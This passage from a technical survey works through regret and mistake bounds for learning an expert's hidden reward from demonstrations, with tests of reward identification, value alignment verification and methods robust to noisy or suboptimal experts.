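Some stretches are still active at the end. The estimate may not have moved far enough for a full refund, so each of them can leave up to (9/8)α²s_t² uncovered. To limit the total, Gupta and colleagues build a matrix from I and these surviving stretches alone. The trace of its inverse starts at d, and each surviving stretch lowers it by at least s_t²/9, so their s_t² add up to at most 9d. With α = 1/(3√d), the uncovered cost is at most 9/8 in total. The squared distance is at most 1 at the start, so

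$$\alpha\sum_t r_t\le 1+\frac98=\frac{17}{8},\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_T\le 2\sum_t r_t\le\frac{51}{4}\sqrt d.$$

This is less than 13√d. For ten unknowns it is about 40, while the known tasks force a deterministic learner to lose 6.3.

The constants have no slack, so the learner has to revoke each stretch exactly at the edge. If it did so earlier, the amount recovered might not offset the move. If it took a full step before checking the slabs, the estimate could overshoot an edge by any multiple of the slab's width, and the term in r_t could exceed the progress.

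*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) later relaxed this requirement. Its stretches have at most a sixth of the weight, which allows for an overshoot. The learner divides its move into steps short enough that the estimate is never more than three half-widths from a slab's centre when it revokes the stretch. The paper also adapts the method to other sets of possible rewards. If the hidden reward consists of non-negative weights that add up to 1, the regret is only of order log d for menus of fixed diameter.

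### Computing time and what remains open

The learner of Gupta and colleagues is deterministic and proper, and doesn't need the horizon as an input. Up to t − 1 stretches can be active in task t, so the update takes up to order td² + t²d operations. A variant skips any stretch with s_t² at most (t + 1)⁻⁴, which barely changes the regret bound. This leaves at most about 5,500 stretches active at once with ten unknowns and a million tasks. The variant's average work per task falls to order d² log T. A rounded version also keeps regret of order √d, using a number of bit operations polynomial in d and log t.

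Gupta and colleagues leave open whether regret of order √d is possible with work per task that is polynomial in d and independent of T. Sakaue's later algorithm does not settle this, because its average work per task on the ball includes a factor of log T. Cai and colleagues' update takes order d² operations in every task, but its regret bound is of order d.

AI systems found the proofs for both fast methods. Cogentic, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the proof for Cai and colleagues' method, and Colosseum, built on Gemini 4, found the proof for Gupta and colleagues' method. The proof checker Lean has verified all of Gupta and colleagues' results and the existence of Sakaue's randomised learner with regret of order √d.

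The table gives the bounds for ten unknowns without task rewards, both in the unit ball and in the cube of the 2017 paper. Most of the cube bounds are √d times the ball bounds. The vote's cube bound comes from applying Dewasurendra's theorem directly with a grid of candidates, which gives 6d + 4 for finite menus.

| Method | Growth in the ball | Ball, d = 10 | Cube, d = 10 | Work per task, besides planning |
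|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote across accuracies | d | 96 | 64 | exponential in d |
| Permanent stretches | d | 208 | 657 | order d² |
| Matrix weights | √d | 6.6 million | 21 million | no polynomial bound |
| Revocable stretches | √d | 40 | 128 | order d² log T on average, with skipping |

The cube is the natural setting for decision processes. In it, the vote has the lowest bound, but only revocable stretches achieve regret of order d in polynomial time.

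### From regret to mistakes

Every mistake loses more than ε, so a learner whose regret is at most B makes fewer than B/ε mistakes. In the cube, the bound of Gupta and colleagues is 12.75d, which gives at most

$$\frac{12.75\,d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes. For ten unknowns and ε = 0.01 this is 12,750, while a learner that cuts through the centroid after each reported mistake makes at most 131.

Although its bound is larger, this learner needs no verdicts. It also doesn't fix ε in advance, so the bound holds for all tolerances at once. The total loss over the run is at most 127.5, so the same run has at most 1,275 losses above 0.1 and at most 12,750 above 0.01.

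Dewasurendra's vote has a much better bound on the number of large losses because its proof limits that number directly at each accuracy. With the grid of candidates, at most (j + 1)d + j tasks have a loss above 2¹⁻ʲ. For ten unknowns and j = 8, at most 98 losses are above 0.0078. A learner with unlimited computing time can therefore keep its mistakes to order d log(1/ε) without any verdicts. The regret bounds for the fast methods don't guarantee so few mistakes.

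## Testing whether the reward has been identified

A learner can act well indefinitely without knowing the expert's reward. If the café task keeps coming back, for instance, it only has to copy the first demonstration. A bound on total loss therefore doesn't show that the learner has identified the reward. For the revocation method, Gupta and colleagues prove that the distance between the final estimate and the hidden reward is at most √(17/8), or about 1.46, times the radius of the initial ball. But the learner's first estimate, the centre of that ball, is already within one radius of the hidden reward. The guarantee therefore allows the last estimate to be worse than the first, even though the total loss stays below 13√d. This is partly because their protocol has no task rewards, so no learner could find the length of the hidden reward.

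### When no task could cause a mistake

Amin and colleagues give a condition under which a learner that makes no mistakes does know the reward. Suppose the learner acts on an estimate c and would lose at most the tolerance ε on every possible task, whatever the menu, the task reward and how the learner breaks ties. Then every coordinate of c is within ε of the corresponding coordinate of the hidden reward θ*.

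To prove this, suppose that c(j) differs from θ*(j) by more than ε for some coordinate j. Consider a task with reward R = −c and two actions, the zero vector and e_j, which has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Under c + R both actions are worth 0, so the learner may pick either. Under θ* + R the zero vector is worth 0 and e_j is worth θ*(j) − c(j), which is more than ε away from 0. The learner may therefore pick an action that is worse than the other by more than ε, which is a mistake and contradicts the assumption.

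The tie shortens the proof but isn't essential. If θ*(j) is 0.03 above c(j) and ε is 0.01, lowering R(j) by a further 0.01 makes the learner strictly prefer the zero vector, and choosing it still loses 0.02.

The converse also holds, up to a factor of two. If every coordinate of c is within ε/2 of its true value, no task can cause a loss above ε, as with the estimates from binary search.

However, the learner cannot check the condition by waiting. Even after a million tasks without a mistake, it could still make one on a later task, because the mistake bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur.

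### A fixed environment and a free task reward

The proof above requires e_j to be among the available actions. In the fixed-environment version of the problem, the learner is given one set of K actions and can choose only the task reward. If some direction v has the same inner product with all K feature vectors, the hidden reward along v adds the same amount to every action, so no task reward can reveal it.

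Amin and colleagues measure how much the feature vectors vary by a spread score. Subtract the average feature vector x̄ from each feature vector, and put the results side by side in a matrix. The spread is the d-th largest singular value of this matrix, which means that

$$\mathrm{spread}(X)^2=\min_{\|u\|=1}\ \sum_{a=1}^{K}\big(u^{\top}(x^{a}-\bar x)\big)^2 .$$

It records the variation in the direction where the actions differ least. A positive spread requires at least d + 1 actions. In that case, they prove, some sequence of task rewards of length order d² log(d/ε) brings the centre c of the ellipsoid to within

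$$\max_j|\theta_*(j)-c(j)|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{spread}(X)}\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2}} .$$

In each task the learner sets R = −c, as in the previous proof. Every action is then worth 0 under the learner's estimate, and its true value is (θ* − c)ᵀx, so only the error in the estimate can make the expert prefer one action to another. Most other task rewards would reveal less about this error. If R were 5 higher for one action than for any other, the expert and the learner could both choose that action even if the estimate was wrong.

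Write y for the error θ* − c. Over all ordered pairs of different actions, the squared differences in true value add up to 2K times the sum of (yᵀ(xᵃ − x̄))², which is at least 2K · spread² · ‖y‖². There are K(K − 1) such pairs, so for at least one of them the difference is at least

$$\|y\|\cdot\mathrm{spread}(X)\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}} .$$

If the error is larger than the theorem allows, this exceeds ε. The worst action then counts as a mistake, and the learner can cut the ellipsoid through its centre. Since the number of such cuts is limited, the error must eventually fall below the bound.

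The theorem guarantees only that suitable tie-breaks exist. The learner doesn't know which action is worst, and if it proposes a good one, the expert accepts it and the ellipsoid doesn't change. The learner can fix this by proposing all K actions in turn under the same task reward. If the expert rejects one, the learner gets the expert's demonstration. If the expert accepts them all, no two actions differ in true value by more than ε, and the learner can stop.

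The two menus below show how much the spread matters. Both have two unknowns and three actions, so the square root in the bound is 1. The last two columns give the tolerance at which the theorem guarantees an accuracy of 0.01, and the ellipsoid method's limit on mistakes at that tolerance.

| Feature vectors | Spread | Accuracy by the theorem | Tolerance needed | Mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
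| 0, e₁, e₂ | 0.577 | 1.73ε | 0.0058 | 82 |
| 0, e₁, 0.01·e₂ | 0.0071 | 141ε | 0.00007 | 135 |

In the second menu, the third action spends only one per cent of its time in the second state. With ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an estimate of that state's reward only to within 1.41, although the learner already knew that the reward lay between −1 and 1. A stricter tolerance solves this with only 53 more corrections, but the expert would have to notice losses smaller than 0.0001. The uncertainty is harmless while the menu stays the same, but becomes harmful once another environment offers e₂ itself.

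The theorem's bound is also somewhat loose. If the expert accepts all three actions in the first menu, comparing e₁ and e₂ with the zero vector shows that both coordinates are within ε. In the second menu, the same comparison gives 100ε for the second coordinate, while the theorem gives 141ε. The gap widens with more unknowns, and for a hundred unknowns and the menu 0, e₁, …, e₁₀₀, the theorem gives 71ε while the direct comparison still gives ε.

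When the actions are the policies of a large maze, K is extremely large and the square root makes the bound useless. Amin and colleagues note that the result holds for any subset of the actions, so the learner can use a small, varied set of policies instead.

### Measuring what remains of the uncertainty set

A learner that doesn't control the tasks can still measure how precisely it knows the reward. This is easy with the ellipsoid method, because an ellipsoid with centre c and matrix A extends exactly √A_jj on either side of the centre in coordinate j. The hidden reward's coordinate j is therefore within √A_jj of c(j). If √A_jj is at most ε/2 for every j, no future task can cause a mistake.

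After the two cuts in the earlier example, each width was 1.09, which is no better than the starting assumption that each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The exact uncertainty set, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), narrows the second coordinate to between 0 and 1 but still allows the first to be anything from −1 to 1. With more unknowns, the learner can find each coordinate's range by solving two linear programs.

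Without task rewards, the learner can use the angle α from the circumcentre rule of Besbes and colleagues, which limits the loss in any new task to sin α. If α exceeds 90 degrees, the worst possible loss is 1. To rule out losses above 0.01, the learner must reduce α to 0.57 degrees. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so a thousand demonstrations of the same task give the same guarantee as one.

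These tests are valid for every future task, even one chosen by an adversary. However, a learner may never pass them, because it may never see the tasks that would determine the remaining coordinates.

### Counting tasks without a mistake

A weaker guarantee is available if the tasks are independent draws from a single distribution. The learner freezes its estimate and counts consecutive tasks without a mistake. If its mistake rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of n such tasks in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. So 299 tasks in a row without a mistake give 95 per cent confidence that the mistake rate is below 1 per cent.

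A reasonably good estimate often fails this test. An estimate with a true mistake rate of 0.5 per cent passes only 22 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would need a mistake rate of about 0.017 per cent.

Freezing the estimate also matters, because a learner that corrects its estimate after each mistake and restarts the count gets many chances to pass by luck. With ten unknowns and ε = 0.01, a learner that uses exact centroids makes at most 131 mistakes, so it tries at most 132 estimates. Dividing the 5 per cent risk among these estimates raises the required mistake-free run from 299 tasks to 784. Such a learner is certain to stop after at most 103,488 tasks.

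A run of clean tasks limits how often the learner makes mistakes but not how serious each mistake is, and the limit holds only for the distribution the tasks were drawn from. Suppose the learner is wrong about the hall, and one task in a thousand depends on the hall. The learner has a 74 per cent chance of passing the 299-task test. If the building is then rearranged so that every task depends on the hall, the learner may be wrong every time.

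### Guarantees without a separate test

The demonstrations used for learning can also provide a guarantee. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees an optimal expert's choices in T independent tasks and picks a reward that explains them all. If several rewards explain them all, the learner picks the one that minimises a fixed convex function, such as squared length.

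With d unknowns, at most d of the demonstrations determine which reward this is. Removing any of the others would leave the estimate unchanged, so they work almost like test tasks. Fatemi and colleagues use a theorem of Campi and Garatti from 2008 to make this exact. The expert's action fails to be optimal under the estimate in at most a fraction p of new tasks, with confidence 1 − β, if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{T}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{T-i}\ \le\ \beta .$$

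For one unknown (d = 1), the condition is (1 − p)ᵀ ≤ β, which again gives 299 demonstrations for p = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. Ten unknowns require about 1,570 demonstrations, and a hundred require about 11,700. A simpler but looser formula, p = 2(d + ln(1/β))/T, gives 2,600 for ten unknowns.

The mismatch rate, averaged over the demonstrations, is at most d/(T + 1). To see why, suppose we draw T + 1 tasks and leave one out at random. The estimate from the other T can be wrong about the missing task only if that task is one of the d or fewer that determine the estimate from all T + 1.

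However, this guarantee means only that the expert's action is among the best under the estimate, and many actions may be tied for best. In an example by Fatemi and colleagues, an action is a pair of numbers a₁ and a₂ between −1 and 1. The expert always chooses a₁ = 1, and chooses a₂ = −1 or a₂ = 1 depending on the context. A reward that increases with a₁ and does not depend on a₂ is consistent with every demonstration, however many there are. A learner that maximizes this reward can still choose the wrong a₂ in every task.

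To avoid such ties, the estimated reward must score each demonstrated action above every alternative by at least the distance between their feature vectors. This stricter requirement excludes the reward that ignores a₂, without changing the number of demonstrations needed. The learner's best action is then unique and matches the expert's in all but a fraction p of new tasks. This also requires the set of rewards consistent with the data to have positive volume, which is always true if the menus are finite and the expert's best action is unique.

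No learner can improve on the growth with d/T. Fatemi and colleagues show that for any learner there is a reward and a distribution of tasks that require on the order of (d + log(1/β))/p demonstrations. For rules that pick a corner of the consistent set by minimising a linear function, they also construct a single distribution that is hard at every sample size, with an expected total loss of at least d ln((T + 1)/(d + 1)). They conclude that, for these rules, independent tasks are effectively as hard as adversarial ones, since the adversarial upper bounds they compare with also grow as d ln T. But the later bound by Gupta and colleagues doesn't grow with T even when an adversary sets the tasks, so the logarithm comes from the corner-picking rules rather than the problem itself.

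Fatemi and colleagues ran experiments in which the expert chose among 15 actions with 5, 10 or 20 unknowns, and the learner saw up to 300 demonstrations. They tested the estimates on 1,000 new contexts in each of ten runs. The share of wrong choices fell roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of demonstrations, and the estimate with the margin requirement did best for every number of unknowns. The simulated experts never erred, and the new contexts came from the same distribution as those in the demonstrations.

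### Examining a learner

So far the learner has assessed itself, but the expert may prefer to test it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that determines whether a learner's behaviour is good enough under the expert's reward.

Suppose that the learner maximises some reward with weights w on features that it shares with the expert. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally for the expert afterwards. Brown and colleagues prove that everything the learner might do in this environment is optimal for the expert if

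$$w^{\top}\big(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\big)>0$$

for every state s, every action a that is optimal there for the expert and every action b that isn't. The inequality has to be strict. A learner with zero weights satisfies the weaker version with "at least" and may still do anything.

The number of questions needed depends on what the learner can answer. If it can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can report only the rewards of single states, the expert needs at most as many questions as there are features. If it can only compare trajectories, each answer gives one inequality. In a small grid with a goal, land and water, two comparisons were enough to check that the learner would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and would rather cross land than water.

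If the expert can only watch samples of the learner's actions and can't assume that the learner maximises anything, no finite number of observations can prove that the learner always acts optimally. A learner that takes a wrong action in some state once in a hundred visits has a 5 per cent chance of making no mistake there in 299 visits.

Each of these examinations covers a single environment. Brown and colleagues also describe an examination that covers every environment with the same states and needs only two test environments. Both use Amin and Singh's gambles between the best and worst states. The expert's reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is now the probability of reaching the best state. In the first environment, each state's α is slightly below its scaled reward, so the learner should stay in every state. In the second, each α is slightly above the scaled reward, so the learner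 should gamble in every state.

In the earlier example, the office's scaled reward was 0.25. With a margin of 0.01, the learner should decline a gamble with α = 0.24 and accept one with α = 0.26. If it does both, its own scaled reward for the office is between 0.24 and 0.26. If every state passes this test, the learner's loss in any environment is at most twice the margin, with values measured as weighted averages of scaled rewards.

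Checking a reward takes two experiments because the examiner already knows where to put the thresholds, whereas the number needed to find a reward grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. Each experiment still involves a decision in every state. A learner can fail the test even if its losses would have been acceptable, for instance if its reward for a single state is off by one and a half margins. The proof divides by the range of the learner's reward, so it doesn't cover a learner that is indifferent between all states and gives the right answers by chance.

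A more serious obstacle is that the examiner needs the expert's reward as numbers, which the expert can't provide in the repeated problem. Brown and colleagues therefore tried to build the examination from the expert's preferences between trajectories in a driving simulator. They collected up to 100 preferences and dropped the redundant ones. When a program with a known reward supplied the preferences, the best examinations classified every test reward correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot where people supplied the preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

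The repeated problem offers another way around this, because the learner's estimate c is explicit even if the expert's reward isn't. In the environment used for binary search, the expert can stay in each state or leave for the reference state. The learner first sets the task reward to −c − ε in every state except the reference state. If the expert leaves all of them, no coordinate of the hidden reward is more than ε above the estimate. The learner then sets the task reward in those states to −c + ε. If the expert stays in all of them, no coordinate is more than ε below the estimate. Two demonstrations can therefore confirm an estimate to within ε, however it was obtained, as long as the learner controls the environment and the expert makes no errors.

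### Deciding when demonstrations are enough

A robot in someone's kitchen usually has neither that control nor thousands of independent tasks. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) lets the robot decide when it can stop asking for demonstrations. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it after each demonstration, assuming that the expert picks better actions more often according to an exponential formula. It plans to act on the most probable reward.

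The robot then draws many rewards from the updated distribution and computes how much its policy would lose under each. It expresses the loss as a share of the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random,

$$\frac{V^{\text{best}}-V^{\text{robot}}}{V^{\text{best}}-V^{\text{random}}},$$

so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The robot stops when it is confident that the 95th percentile of these losses is below a threshold chosen by the expert. Since a finite sample might understate that percentile, the robot uses one of the larger sampled losses as a safe upper estimate. This takes at least 59 samples, because with fewer there is more than a 5 per cent chance that even the largest loss lies below the true 95th percentile. The calculation treats the samples as independent, though the random walk that produces them makes successive samples similar.

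Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in two discrete and two continuous environments. One stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The other holds out some demonstrations and stops when the policy agrees with all of them. In the discrete environments, the new rule was nearly always right about whether the policy's loss was below the threshold, and it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The stable-policy rule needed slightly fewer still but was much less reliable, since a policy can stay the same just because successive demonstrations show the same thing.

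Older guarantees, which don't use a prior distribution over rewards, require far more demonstrations. For a threshold of 0.1 in a set of grid environments, a bound by Abbeel and Ng requires 1,624,056 and one by Syed and Schapire requires 3,654,126. In a 5 × 5 grid, the Bayesian bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Much of this reduction comes from the Bayesian bound's assumptions, so the bound is only as good as the robot's initial distribution, its list of features and its model of how the expert chooses.

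It also measures the loss in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. In the café task, a robot could correctly declare after a few detours that it had seen enough for that task, while rewards that disagree about every other building remained almost equally probable. To test whether its reward will transfer, the robot would have to compute the same percentile in the environments where it expects to work.

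Eleven people tried the three rules in the grid and in a driving game, with a loss threshold of 0.3. They demonstrated actions until the robot signaled that it had enough demonstrations, then rated its policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which rule it had used.

| Stopping rule | Grid: share of states shown | Grid: rating | Driving: share of states shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the loss | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
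| Stable policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of states were statistically significant, but those in the ratings were not. With the bound on the loss, people needed to show over 60 per cent fewer states than the simulated experts, perhaps because they chose informative situations instead of random ones. On average, 14 per cent of people's demonstrations in the grid and 8 per cent in the driving game were suboptimal, sometimes under a reward they had written themselves.

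## Noisy, partial and suboptimal demonstrations

The mistake bounds assume that the expert shows the full state occupancy of an optimal policy, and both the mistake and regret bounds assume that the expert never errs. But someone who drives a route once shows a single trajectory rather than the full occupancy, and Trinh and colleagues found that people's demonstrations are sometimes suboptimal.

### Starting from the learner's error

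Amin and colleagues extend the ellipsoid method to trajectories. The learner acts once in each task while the expert watches. A single trajectory can go well or badly by chance, so its total reward doesn't show whether the policy was good. The expert therefore checks each action. Write V*(s) for the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The expert objects to a if

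$$Q^{*}(s,a)<V^{*}(s)-\varepsilon.$$

Having the expert then repeat the whole task from the beginning can mislead the learner. Suppose that the agent reaches a rich room one time in ten, by chance, and an empty room otherwise. In the rich room the best action is worth 1 and the learner's action is worth 0.8, while every action in the empty room is worth 0. The expert objects only to trajectories that reached the rich room, which are worth 0.8, but its own trajectories from the beginning are worth 0.1 on average. The learner's behaviour therefore looks better than the expert's, and a cut based on this comparison could remove the hidden reward. On average, nine out of ten of the expert's trajectories also end in the empty room, so they provide no information about the rich room.

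Amin and colleagues therefore have the expert start from the state where the learner erred. If the expert could show its full state occupancy from there, the ellipsoid method would work unchanged. The erring state simply becomes the task's starting state, and the mistake bound already allows an adversary to choose that. A bad action also implies a bad policy from that state, because the learner's policy π satisfies

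$$V^{\pi}(s)\le Q^{*}(s,\pi(s))<V^{*}(s)-\varepsilon.$$

### Cutting after a batch of mistakes

The expert shows one trajectory of ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which is 48 steps for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The states in this trajectory give only a rough estimate of the expert's state occupancy. If the learner made a cut after every trajectory, one unlucky trajectory could permanently remove the hidden reward.

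The learner instead keeps its centre c fixed until it has made n mistakes. It averages the expert's n observed occupancies and the n occupancies of its own policies, which it can compute exactly, and uses the difference v̄ between the two averages for a single cut. The tasks in the batch may all be different. Each mistake has a margin above ε, so with exact occupancies the average margin (θ* − c)ᵀv̄ would also exceed ε. Ending the trajectories early reduces it by at most ε/3. If sampling error takes away at most another ε/3, the cut keeps the hidden reward and a small cube around it. The earlier volume argument, with ε/3 in place of ε, then limits the number of cuts to

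$$U=2d(d+1)\ln\frac{12\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

The batch size follows from Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random errors can drift from zero when each has mean zero given the earlier ones. Here no single error exceeds 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum stays below 4√(2n ln(2U/δ)) in all U batches. It has to stay below nε/3, so the learner needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{288}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2U}{\delta}.$$

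For ten unknowns, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there are at most 1,307 cuts, and each requires a batch of about 313,000 mistakes, so the guarantee allows about 409 million mistakes. It allows 1,065 when the expert shows exact occupancies.

The theorem in the paper gives a much smaller batch size because it divides the logarithm by 32ε², where the proof requires multiplying it by 288/ε². In the example, the theorem's formula gives a batch of 34. Azuma's inequality then bounds the average sampling error only by about 3.2, while the proof requires at most 0.033. The mistake does not affect the growth rate that Amin and colleagues state, d²/ε² up to logarithms.

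With exact occupancies, the mistake bound depended on the tolerance only through a logarithm. Here the learner has to detect a margin of size ε in noisy averages. The noise in an average of n trajectories shrinks only like 1/√n, so n must grow like 1/ε². Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound to 58 billion mistakes, compared with 1,571 for exact occupancies.

These bounds cover the worst case, in which every trajectory is as misleading as possible and every mistake exceeds the tolerance only slightly. If the environment and the expert's policy are deterministic, one trajectory per cut is enough, and the same argument gives a bound of 1,154. Cutting through the centroid also lowers the bounds in the random case, to 104 cuts and about 25 million mistakes in total. But whichever centre the learner uses, the batch rule is impractical at the batch size used in the proof, because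 the learner must repeat its errors hundreds of thousands of times before it changes its estimate.

### One wrong demonstration

Averaging reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to an expert who demonstrates the wrong behavior. Suppose the only unknown is the café's reward, which is 0.6, and the learner knows that it lies between −1 and 1. In the first task, the learner goes to the café, and the expert wrongly objects and demonstrates staying away. The learner then discards every value above 0, including the true one.

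From then on, the task reward in the café is −0.3 in every task, so going there is worth 0.3 and staying away is worth 0. The learner's estimate is −0.5, so it stays away. The expert correctly objects, and the estimate moves to −0.25, then to −0.125, and so on. The estimate never rises above 0, so the learner loses 0.3 in every task, however many correct demonstrations it sees.

The learner can eventually detect errors from the size of its uncertainty set. If every demonstration is correct, the set always contains a cube with sides of ε/2. With ten unknowns and ε = 0.01, a learner that cuts through the centroid can make at most 131 mistakes before the set is too small to contain that cube, so a 132nd mistake proves that at least one demonstration was wrong. The learner can't tell which, but it can discard all its cuts and start again. Each restart discards at least one wrong demonstration,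 so C wrong demonstrations lead to at most 132C + 131 mistakes, and the learner doesn't need to know C. Restarting works only if errors are rare. If one demonstration in a hundred is wrong, 73 per cent of runs of 132 demonstrations contain an error, and the learner may keep restarting indefinitely.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* also uses restarts, for M-convex menus, where only the order of the hidden reward's coordinates matters. The learner draws an arrow from item i to item j when a demonstration implies that i is worth more. In the paper's example, the true order from most to least valuable is 1, 2, 3, and a wrong demonstration adds an arrow from 3 to 2. The next menu offers items 1 and 2, and the learner still chooses correctly. Later, a correct demonstration adds an arrow from 2 to 3, which creates a cycle. No reward with distinct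 coordinates can explain a cycle, so the learner restarts.

The regret is of order (C + 1)d log d. For the diner who chooses among ten dishes, one wrong demonstration raises the limit on disagreements from 32 to 65. The method requires distinct coordinates because two equally good items could also produce a cycle.

### An expert that is only as good as the learner

Variable-metric methods for bounding regret, such as the online Newton step and its successors, update an estimate of the reward without ruling any reward out, so later demonstrations can correct the estimate after a wrong demonstration.

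The cutting-plane guarantees also do not require an optimal expert. In the cutting-plane game, the learner's loss in round t is r_t = (θ* − p_t)ᵀv_t, where p_t is its estimate and v_t is the direction from its action to the expert's. The proofs by Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues use the expert's optimality only to show that r_t is never negative. This holds whenever the expert's action is at least as good as the learner's under the expert's own reward. A senior doctor who always matches or improves on the junior's suggestion therefore gives the same guarantee as one who always finds the best treatment.

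However, the regret then measures the learner's loss relative to the expert's action, not the best action. This is unavoidable in general. Sakaue and colleagues point out that an expert that always demonstrates the zero vector reveals nothing about its reward, so no learner could match the best action.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as the learner improves. A mediocre expert may beat the learner in every task at first, but once the learner finds better actions than the expert's, the demonstrations point in the wrong direction.

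### A budget for wrong directions

Cai and colleagues measure such errors by the total corruption C, the sum of |r_t| over the tasks where r_t is negative. Their proof tracks the squared distance between the estimate and the hidden reward. Apart from a term that comes from the step itself, a correct demonstration with loss r_t lowers this squared distance by at least αr_t, where α is the step size, and a wrong one raises it by at most 3α|r_t|. All the errors together can therefore raise it by at most 3αC, and the regret is of order d + C.

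To get this bound, the learner must know an upper limit on C in advance and take smaller steps if the limit is high. The permanent stretches in their method shorten each step, so the estimate can move only a limited total distance. An adversary could use wrong demonstrations to push the estimate away until the remaining steps are too short to bring it back. The learner would then lose a fixed amount in every task, even if all later demonstrations were correct.

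Cai and colleagues show that halving the two constants in their update is enough to absorb corruption of order d, even when C is unknown. For ten unknowns, their proof then covers any C up to 23. The regret bound at C = 23 is about 415, compared with 208 for the original method with an error-free expert.

Gupta and colleagues get order √d + C without knowing C at all, because their method can revoke stretches. Only one step of their proof relies on r_t not being negative. They give the corrected inequality for that step without writing out the rest. Carrying it through gives

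$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\frac{51}{4}\sqrt d+6C,$$

which is about 178 for ten unknowns and C = 23. No method can improve on the order √d + C in the worst case.

The corruption C can be large even when the expert's errors are almost harmless, because v_t always has length 1. Suppose two actions are 0.01 apart, and the expert picks one that is 0.005 worse than the learner's. This error can increase C by as much as 0.5, the same as a serious error between two actions that are far apart.

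### The expert's total shortfall

Sakaue and colleagues avoid this problem by using Δ_T, the sum of how far each of the expert's actions falls short of the best action available. The near-tie above adds only 0.005 to Δ_T if the learner's action was the best one.

The online Newton step still works with such an expert, but its regret bound grows in proportion to Δ_T. An expert that loses 0.001 in every task would then prevent the learner's average regret from falling to zero. Sakaue and colleagues reduce the dependence to a square root, with regret of order

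$$d\ln T+\sqrt{\Delta_T\,d\ln T}.$$

Their proof again uses z_t = (θ* − p_t)ᵀδ_t, where δ_t is the expert's action minus the learner's. With an optimal expert, z_t lies between 0 and a bound B, so z_t² ≤ Bz_t. With a suboptimal one, z_t can be negative, but never by more than the expert's shortfall in that task. This gives

$$z_t^2\le Bz_t+2B\,(\text{shortfall in task }t).$$

With learning rate η, the online Newton step guarantees that the sum of z_t is at most of order (d ln T)/η plus η times the sum of z_t². The best learning rate depends on how often and how badly the expert errs, which the learner doesn't know. The learner therefore uses MetaGrad, which runs about ln T copies of the online Newton step with different learning rates and combines their estimates, giving more weight to copies that have done well. The combination does nearly as well as a single copy with the best rate.

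If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, the average of all the estimates also explains new choices by the same expert well. When every shortfall is at most Δ, the average's excess loss over the hidden reward is of order

$$\frac{d\ln T}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,d\ln T}{T}}.$$

The loss is how far the expert's action falls short of the best action under a given reward. The excess loss vanishes as T grows, even though the expert keeps making small errors. A bound proportional to Δ_T would not guarantee this.

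In November 2026, Sakaue removed the dependence on the number of tasks by combining this idea with Gupta and colleagues' revocable stretches. When the hidden reward lies in the unit ball and the menus have bounded diameter, the regret against the expert's actions is of order

$$\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt{\Delta_T}.$$

The learner again combines several copies with different settings. Copy i (i = 0, 1, 2, …) starts in task 2ⁱ and is tuned for a larger total shortfall than the copies before it. Because the copies start one by one and the combination favours older ones, the bound does not depend on the number of tasks.

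Suppose an expert loses 0.001 per task over a million tasks, so that Δ_T is 1,000. With ten unknowns, and ignoring constant factors, the MetaGrad bound on regret against the expert is about 510 and the new bound is about 59. The learner's loss against the best actions is higher because it also includes the expert's own loss of 1,000. A learner with low regret therefore performs about as well as the expert, and falls short of the best actions by a similar amount.

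| Method | Measure of the expert's errors | Growth of regret against the expert's actions | Needs to know the measure in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGrad (Sakaue and colleagues) | Total shortfall Δ_T | d ln T + √(Δ_T d ln T) | No |
| Permanent stretches (Cai and colleagues) | Total corruption C | d + C | Upper limit |
| Revocable stretches (Gupta and colleagues) | Total corruption C | √d + C | No |
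| Combined revocable learners (Sakaue) | Total shortfall Δ_T | √d + d^(1/4)√Δ_T | No |

### Answers that are wrong at random

An expert that errs at a constant rate may have a total shortfall that grows for ever, and then all these bounds grow too. But if the errors are random, a learner can sometimes keep its total error bounded. Sakaue shows this for a guessing problem close to that of Lobel and colleagues, in which the learner finds out only whether each guess was too high or too low. Each answer is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, where κ is above 0 but unknown. The expected sum of the absolute errors is then at most of order

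$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\kappa^2},$$

however many guesses the learner makes. No method can improve on this order when the wrong answers are independent and equally frequent in every round.

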